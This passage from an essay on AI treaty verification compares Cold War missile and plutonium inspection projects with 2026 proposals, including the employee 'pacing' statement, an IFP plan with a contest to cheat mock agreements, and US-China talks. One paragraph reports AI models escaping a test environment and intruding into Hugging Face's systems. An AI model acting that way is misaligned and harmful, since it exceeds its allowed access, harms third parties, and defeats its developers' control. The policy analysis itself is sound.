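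The department's contractor describes the ultrasonic tag less favourably. In *Tagging RDT&E* (1994), Hill, Dreasei and colleagues report that it too often failed to recognise a casing it had already read, and that its developers recommended putting it into storage. The painted tag was closer to completion. The contractor had built ten working reading systems for it, which needed at most minor changes before inspectors could use them.

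The contract also gives an idea of how much labour it takes to turn a laboratory device into field equipment. The government first authorised 67,500 hours of work and later raised this to 170,444. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 85 years of one person's time, near the top of Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 50 to 90 years for the main parts of a flexible guarantee system for AI chips. The tag contract covered tests of many designs but not most of the laboratories' original research.

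#### What START used instead

START, which the two presidents signed on 31 July 1991, did not use any of these tags. Each country put its own identifiers on its own missiles, and the other side's inspectors had the right to read them. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), each missile that left the Votkinsk plant had an identifier inscribed on it. START did not allow X-ray imaging either, so the inspectors who stayed at Votkinsk under the new treaty went back to taking measurements and inspecting by eye.

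An inscribed number is much less secure than a random pattern of crystals because the owner could inscribe the same number on two missiles. Inspectors would discover the duplicate only if they saw both missiles or had other evidence.

Fuller does not know for certain why the negotiators rejected the advanced tags. He suggests that one or both governments may have found them too complicated or too intrusive, or that American officials simply wanted to finish the treaty. All of these are plausible. Painting foreign material onto a nuclear missile, or running a scanner over its casing, could raise safety concerns and give away information. The United States would also have had to consider the effect on its own missiles.

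The engineers also did not know what the treaty's terms would be. Fuller recalls that the expanded programme began with few formal criteria, if any, and that its goals kept changing. American officials judged the tags as if US inspectors would apply them to Soviet missiles, but the treaty left this to the missiles' owner. Hill and colleagues first based their durability standards on a demanding American missile project. In April 1991, less than four months before the treaty was signed, they recommended relaxing several of these standards because nobody yet knew what the inspection rules would be.

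This is good evidence for the objection about fit and makes that objection more precise. The laboratories correctly predicted that START would need a way to identify individual missiles, but not how much security the governments would give up for a simpler method. The American Chip Security Act changed similarly when legislators began to accept audits in place of location technology.

The simpler method may also have been good enough. Baker found that inspections under the US–Soviet missile treaties mostly involved simple measurement. He knows of no major failure in the INF or START verification systems, though an undetected violation would not appear in that record. The two countries also had satellites and other intelligence, so the tags never had to expose cheating by themselves. An AI treaty might likewise work with less secure chips if inspectors could combine them with visits, sales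 records and whistleblowers.

Developing the tags during negotiations did not ensure that they would fit the final treaty. The United States was negotiating START throughout the programme, officials met every month to review the tags, and by 1989 the American side was demonstrating Sandia's design to the Soviet delegation. If developers that close to the talks could misjudge the final terms, AI researchers working years before any talks should expect to do so more often.

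### Checking plutonium without seeing the design

Dismantling warheads leaves plutonium that a country could use in new ones. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could monitor surplus weapons material and confirm that neither country was returning it to military use.

IAEA inspectors normally weigh nuclear material, take samples and measure its exact composition. For a piece of a warhead, these details can be secret, and the two countries could not disclose them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and their own laws. They could have removed the secrets by melting the pieces down first. But in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), Thomas Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project, warned that if inspectors had to wait for the melting, decades might pass before they saw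 the material.

#### How the information barrier works

The experts chose an information barrier, a device that measures secret data and shows inspectors only whether an object passes. For plutonium, it worked roughly like this:

1. Detectors measure the neutrons and gamma rays coming from a closed container. Shielding stops any signals from leaving the equipment or entering it.
2. A computer inside the shielding works out what kind of plutonium is present and how much.
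3. The computer compares the results with three agreed standards. There must be plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be 0.1 or less, as in weapons material, and the mass must be above an agreed minimum.
4. The inspectors see whether the object passed or failed, but none of the measurements.

If anyone opens the equipment, a security circuit switches it off.

If the agreed minimum were two kilograms, for example, a three-kilogram piece and a four-kilogram piece would give the same result, so the inspectors could not learn the mass of either. They also could not tell whether the plutonium had come from a warhead, because any weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum would pass. That was acceptable for monitoring surplus material, but it would not have confirmed that a country had dismantled a particular warhead.

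An information barrier has the same purpose as zero-knowledge proofs and neutral data centres for AI. It relies on shielding and electronics instead of mathematics, so both sides have to trust the machine.

The owner of the plutonium feared that the device might leak secrets. Shea explains that each device therefore had to be made in the country that would use it and approved by that country's security officials. The IAEA then had to make sure that the owner had not built a machine that always showed a pass. One test was to measure reference samples that were known to pass or fail. The experts also considered having the owner make several identical copies, so that the IAEA could take one away to examine and keep the others under seal. In 2001, five years into the work, Shea still called this problem the agency's most challenging task.

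AI chips made under the inspected government's authority raise the same problem. Baker and colleagues propose taking chips apart, which resembles examining a random copy.

#### Why nobody used it

The project held 98 joint events in six years, according to the conference abstract *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Its experts built and demonstrated a prototype. By late 2001 they were arranging contracts for the first system meant for a particular site, and a model legal agreement was in its ninth draft. The sites under consideration included a Russian storage facility at Mayak and an American uranium plant in Lynchburg, Virginia.

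In September 2002 the IAEA's director general announced that the preparatory work was largely complete. The two governments then ended the project without using any of it. The joint working group had found no technical problem that would prevent the inspections, although it had not fully settled how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment or what would happen if an object failed inspection.

The remaining disagreements were mostly political. The United States wanted to submit whole warhead components, but Russia wanted to melt its components into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement. New governments in both countries had other priorities, and a separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had drawn attention away from the project. Neither country had ever been legally obliged to submit material, and nobody had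 settled who would pay for the inspections.

The objection about stalled work applies only partly here, because the research did not stall. Both governments supported it, ministers reviewed it every year, and it produced most of its planned results. The work stalled at the next stage, which required signing an agreement and installing the equipment. The governments had wanted to know whether inspections were possible, which is a weaker demand than wanting the inspections.

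### Three projects compared

| | CargoScan | START tags | Trilateral Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Nearly 28 months from signature to use, after some earlier work on factory monitoring | About 6 years to working prototypes | 6 years to a prototype and a draft agreement |
| Who wanted the work | The United States, with rights under a binding treaty | The United States, during negotiations | Two governments and the IAEA, without a commitment to inspections |
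| Fit | Close for the INF Treaty, but START did not allow it | Right purpose, but the treaty used a simpler method | Suited to surplus plutonium, but no agreement followed |
| Result | In use from 1990 | In storage | Never used |

Of the three, only CargoScan, which a binding treaty covered, came into use. The treaty already gave the Americans the right to install it, so they could demand a solution when the Soviet side delayed. The Trilateral experts had no comparable right.

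The times suggest that a well-funded government programme can produce a prototype in about six years, even when the tool must withstand a state's attempts to defeat it. They are not direct estimates of the lead time *L*, because they cover different stages. All three projects also had government money and access to weapons laboratories. Most AI verification researchers have had much less of both, so these cases are weak evidence of how quickly those researchers will progress. They are better evidence of what can happen after the research succeeds.

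### What became of the unused work

Supporters of early research can reply that a tool is not wasted just because one treaty leaves it out. Work on the tool can keep designs available and specialists in practice until governments want them again.

The tags are the best example. Sandia's researchers were still improving the painted tag in the 2010s. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, by Smartt, Sinclair and Sweatt, describes how the tag had evolved with better cameras, computers and materials. *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, by Keith Tolk of Sandia, explains how inspectors could use the same method to check that nobody has replaced a seal or part of a secure container. Fuller says the tag programme also provided a basis for later work on monitoring the Mayak storage site and on warhead dismantlement.

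Researchers also returned to Sandia's "Buddy Tag" of the early 1990s, an idea that may have come too early for START. The owner would keep one tag for each permitted weapon and, at a short-notice inspection, would have to produce as many tags as weapons. Sensors would show if somebody had just moved a tag from another site. Because the tag would not touch the missile or warhead, it would avoid some of the objections to attaching foreign equipment to a weapon.

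The Trilateral work has had less practical use so far. Britain began its own research on warhead verification in 2000, without a treaty to serve, and measured radiation from its own weapons. The British scientists concluded that raw measurements might reveal a warhead's design, so they too saw a need for information barriers. In *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (2015), Rockwood and Shea present a verification framework, based on the Trilateral work, that any nuclear-armed state could complete and use. They also argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* (2015) that the model agreement could still be the starting point for a new one. Shea was not a neutral judge, because he had run the IAEA's part of the project. Thirteen years after the project ended, no state had taken up the framework.

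Equipment that inspectors did use also led to newer equipment. Sandia designed neutron detectors for the INF Treaty in the late 1980s, and its engineers built a new generation for New START, a later US–Russian treaty, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) calls a machine for inspecting cargo at the port of Tacoma, in Washington State, a "direct descendant" of the Votkinsk scanner.

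The simple model needs a small correction to include this. It assumed that early work on a tool that does not fit saves nothing. If a share *r* of that work is still useful for whatever tool the treaty does need, the expected saving becomes

[*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*] × min(*sA*, *L*).

If a tool has an even chance of suiting the agreement, the agreement is three years away and work proceeds at full speed, the original formula gives a saving of 1.5 years. If a fifth of the work on an unsuitable tool can be reused, the saving rises to 1.8 years. At 30% of full speed, reuse raises the saving only from 0.45 to 0.54 years. Reuse therefore makes early research more worthwhile, but it does not make up for slow work or a poor choice of tool.

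The reusable share also shrinks as equipment ages. One of the tag readers ran on a 286 personal computer with a 20-megabyte hard drive. Engineers would have to replace that computer before using the system today, but the pattern of crystals would still work as a tag. In AI, a device designed for one generation of chips would become outdated in the same way, since new generations arrive every few years. Methods of random sampling, tests for tampering and records of successful attacks should stay useful for longer.

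Secrecy made some of this knowledge harder to pass on. The American government classified many of the successful attacks on the missile tags, and the Trilateral partners kept their final technical report confidential. AI verification teams could avoid part of this loss by publishing their results, as the team attacking the methods on Lucid Computing's servers already does. Engineers who later need a different tool can then at least learn which defences failed.

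## The 2026 call for tools to slow AI, and the US-China talks

Governments paid for the tools to inspect missiles and warheads, and officials knew roughly what they wanted to check. Most AI verification teams have no such customer. Two possible customers appeared in 2026, when staff at the leading AI companies asked for tools to slow AI development and the American and Chinese governments opened official talks on AI risks.

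### A request from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing some AI development, in particular AI research done by AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating this research, and that new capabilities might then arrive faster than people could understand or control them. Society might need "the option to buy time", according to the text reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. But competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing.

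The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with outside support, but did not ask anyone to stop. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories also disagreed among themselves.

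SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day. The number later passed 1,300. Signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and the startup Thinking Machines. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list saved by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These four American companies account for 98% of the list, so the statement is evidence of demand on only one side of a possible treaty.

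OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, by Mowshowitz's account. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said his company had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and OpenAI had called for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

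AI companies would be more useful customers than the cloud clients who paid for confidential computing. They want to know whether competitors are keeping to a shared limit, which is close to what a treaty would need. They also run large numbers of AI chips, so they could test experimental equipment without waiting for a foreign government's consent. That would ease the hardware shortage that holds back most research groups.

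But the signatories addressed their request to Washington and did not specify which limits the tools should check. In the simple model, company support could raise *s*, the speed of work before governments ask for it. So far it has done little to raise *q*, the chance that a finished tool fits an agreement's terms.

### The Institute for Progress plan

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) published an assessment of the statement and made 23 recommendations. IFP found some evidence that companies were getting closer to automating AI research, but thought that the effect on AI progress and the resulting risks were poorly understood. It cited estimates by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that full automation would come by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, AI would do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

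Counting from December 2026, the first date leaves one to two years to prepare for verification, less than the two to four years estimated for devices added to existing chips. The second leaves at least five years, enough for those devices and perhaps for new chips, if work starts at full speed now.

IFP considers "pacing" a vague term and proposes a narrower version. Governments and companies would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to other work, such as safety research or putting existing models to wider use. AI could still progress much faster than it does today.

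This version would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to know what a company's chips were working on. A model that answers customers' questions and a model that designs experiments both run as inference, so proof that a chip ran only inference would not be enough for inspectors to distinguish them.

IFP argues that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. Without better tools, it warns, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". Its remedy for a field of barely 50 people is an AI Verification Consortium. AI companies would lead it together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The consortium would give grants to technical teams and organise three larger projects:

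- Testbeds would give researchers AI hardware to tamper with and break. A full rack of current servers can cost over $3 million, so IFP wants AI companies and large cloud companies to contribute equipment.
- Prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as working out from a data centre's power use what kind of job it is running.
- A pilot data centre would show whether the separate tools work together at an acceptable cost. Intelligence agencies would help look for ways to evade them.

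Separately, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science.

#### A contest with mock treaties

The most ambitious prize is a contest in cheating, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The consortium asks AI companies and governments which agreements might be useful.
2. Judges choose the teams, and each team gets a small cluster of chips and a budget for building verification tools.
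3. The teams make mock agreements about how they will use their chips, and then run real AI jobs on them.
4. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without being caught, and to teams that prove another team cheated.

The contest directly answers the objection that research stalls without negotiators. Mock agreements would give engineers deadlines, opponents and definite terms to check. They would help less with making tools that fit an eventual treaty, because the terms would still be guesses, and the START tag engineers guessed wrong even with real negotiations to follow. IFP gives AI companies and national institutes, such as the American and British ones, as examples of possible teams. Unless a Chinese team took part, the contest would not show what China would accept.

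#### Why the government should take part

Philanthropists could set up the consortium alone, but IFP thinks government involvement will probably be crucial, for three reasons. Rival companies may not cooperate closely unless the government leads. Officials can tell engineers which claims an international agreement would need to verify. And early government participation would give other people confidence that the technology was viable.

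The second reason matters most for fit, but it also reveals a weakness in the plan, because officials can pass on negotiators' needs only if they know what they want to negotiate. Officials had that knowledge when Project Vela, IFP's precedent for the DARPA programme, began, because three governments were already negotiating a test ban. Vela is therefore a better precedent for well-funded research during negotiations than for research that begins before them.

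In case the tools are late, IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large numbers of chips and how they use them. The agencies could do this without China's consent, and any treaty would need some of this work anyway to find undeclared data centres.

The US government has since acted on another part of the plan, tighter controls on AI chips, with the November rules on remote access and progress on the Chip Security Act. It is unclear whether it has funded the consortium or a DARPA programme. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, under which developers would send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The reports would inform the US government, but China would have no particular reason to believe them.

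### The official talks, from Beijing to Shenzhen

The talks grew out of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Asked by reporters which guardrails he meant, Trump said, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* noted that the leaders signed nothing. A few days later, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

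*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that in early September officials were preparing the first talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. Paul Triolo, a consultant cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the negotiators to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

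Bessent focused on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, and the two governments agreed to create one when Xi visited Washington later that month. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

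Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, covered in the same article, Bessent said he expected the next meeting to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

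Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They talked for an hour but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

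China's account is less specific. In the state news agency's version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on super intelligence. It does not mention a military agreement, and neither it nor Bessent's account mentions verification. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

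### Is this negotiating demand?

Talks will lead negotiators to want a tool only if the terms under discussion need it. What the US and Chinese governments have announced so far would make little use of the tools that AI verification researchers are building.

| Subject of the talks | What checking it would involve |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Nothing beyond attendance |
| Incident channel | Comparing a government's reports with intelligence and other outside evidence |
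| Exchange of testing methods | Nothing yet, because neither side has promised to use them |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Military orders, procedures and records |

The military commitment is the most specific of these, but the proposed tools are poorly suited to verifying it. A chip could attest to which model it was running, but not to whether an officer had made a real decision or just approved the model's advice. Governments would also be unlikely to allow a rival's equipment in their command systems.

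The incident channel has a different weakness, since developers may be slow to recognize that their own models caused an incident. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. A government that relied on OpenAI for warning would have been equally slow to alert its rival. Better monitoring inside AI companies would help reduce this delay, whether or not a treaty followed.

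The exchange of testing methods could eventually create some demand for verification tools. If the governments agreed on tests for dangerous abilities, they might later promise that companies would run only models that had passed them. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the model on a company's chips was the tested one, which is one of the claims Amodo's tools could help check. But this would take at least two further agreements, one on the tests and one on the promise.

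The agencies behind the talks may not be ready for that. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through on decisions. The problem extends to China. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, observes that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, so the United States proposed many of the items.

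Judging by the public evidence, negotiations have not yet created demand for these tools. But since May the US and Chinese governments have had a regular meeting where it could develop.

### When checking a rule exposes secrets

A government might want limits on AI and still refuse to let a rival check its compliance. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary of their work, a state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is greatest when monitoring from outside is not enough and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

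Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large and fixed, and they look different from civilian buildings. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Inspectors would therefore learn much more than they needed to know.

AI falls between these examples. A large data centre is easy to see and uses a lot of power, but customers, scientists, spies and soldiers may all use the same chips. To check a limit on training, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley points out that a rival could also learn from the answers how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

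#### How better monitoring could hurt

Attestation, information barriers and zero-knowledge proofs are all meant to show whether a state is complying and reveal nothing else. Daley doubts that they can do this fully. Even a series of simple reports could show how often a company runs experiments, and a rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and purchase records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them again in ten years with better AI. A state has to consider that future analysis before it agrees to any inspection.

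His central claim is that a technically better monitor can therefore narrow the room for agreement. A made-up example shows how. Suppose that a treaty uses readings of a data centre's power consumption. The checking side needs at least *n* readings a month to judge compliance, and the inspected side will provide at most *a*. They can agree only if

*n* ≤ *a*.

| Situation | Readings needed (*n*) | Readings accepted (*a*) | Agreement possible? |
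|---|---|---|---|
| Basic analysis | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Better analysis | 20 | 15 | No |
| Better analysis, with the readings filtered | 20 | 50 | Yes |

Better analysis halves the number of readings the checking side needs. But each reading now reveals more, so the inspected side offers only a quarter as many as before, and the agreement becomes impossible. In the third row, a device that both sides trust passes on only information relevant to compliance, so the inspected side is again willing to provide more readings.

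Daley does not estimate which effect would be larger in practice, so his claim is about what could happen. But the simple model leaves out the risk he identifies, that the wrong kind of research might make an agreement less likely. Research on revealing less seems safer than research on measuring more.

Domestic politics can make the problem worse. If a state restricts access to protect its secrets, the other country has more reason to doubt that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in that country can use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets and give the first state another reason to refuse. Daley argues that AI speeds up this cycle because it improves spying and because training methods change quickly.

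#### No shared interest, no treaty

Daley's other, more basic objection is that even perfect verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". His example is a treaty that requires each side to declare large training runs. If both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a permanent lead, both may welcome the warning these declarations give, because it would reduce the chance of a damaging surprise. But if a large lead would be decisive, the country in front has little reason to give any warning.

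The American government's statements in 2026 fit the second case better. Bessent said in May that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance", and in November he called it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump gave the same reason for his reluctance about guardrails. A government that sees its lead as protection could still accept an incident channel, since it would give up almost nothing, but a limit on AI research would be a much larger concession.

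However, interests can change, and the companies' own views changed considerably in 2026. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading advocate of faster AI, said after the Hugging Face break-in that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. A more serious incident could change governments' views in the same way. Verification research would affect what governments could do after such a change, though it could not cause one.

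### Testing together before a treaty

Daley still wants joint testing to start early, so that both sides have a common technical baseline before their positions on a treaty harden. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for the test ban, but he thinks there is less time for AI. He proposes short rounds of tests that participants could revise as the technology changes. The tests could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, with chip makers, cloud companies, AI laboratories and independent scientists taking part.

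These tests would measure whether a tool catches cheating and how much it reveals about the inspected side. Daley's main requirement is "filterability", meaning the inspected side can confirm what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Testers would query the system many times and combine its answers with other data to find out how much a rival could learn. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that the approach would work for a whole treaty against a determined state.

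He also wants the tests to measure how quickly a system gives warning. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after it ends, the developer may already have copied the model. A treaty would need checks during training, a quick way to challenge a suspicious result and penalties agreed in advance. This affects what engineers should build, since some recomputation schemes examine a run only after it ends.

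Joint testing would help with some of the political problem. If tests showed that a tool leaked very little, the inspected government would have a better reason to accept it, and opponents would find it harder to invent new technical doubts just before a deal. Both sides would also learn of any serious leaks while changes were still easy to make. Each government would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and the results would not persuade a country with a decisive lead to give it up.

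Some of this cooperation has begun without official negotiators. On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. They examine past cooperation between the two countries and discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims. They divide the possible methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could do research whose results both would trust.

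Shih and colleagues are cautious about how close this is to practical use, because some of the mechanisms are much less mature than others and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Their paper is evidence that specialists from both sides can work on the same problem in public despite the dispute over chips, though not that either government has asked them to.

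A mandate from the two governments would help such a group most, because it could give it access to official funding, secure laboratories and AI hardware. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly. The governments could do this without first accepting any limit on AI, much as the Geneva disarmament conference did for the test ban in 1976.
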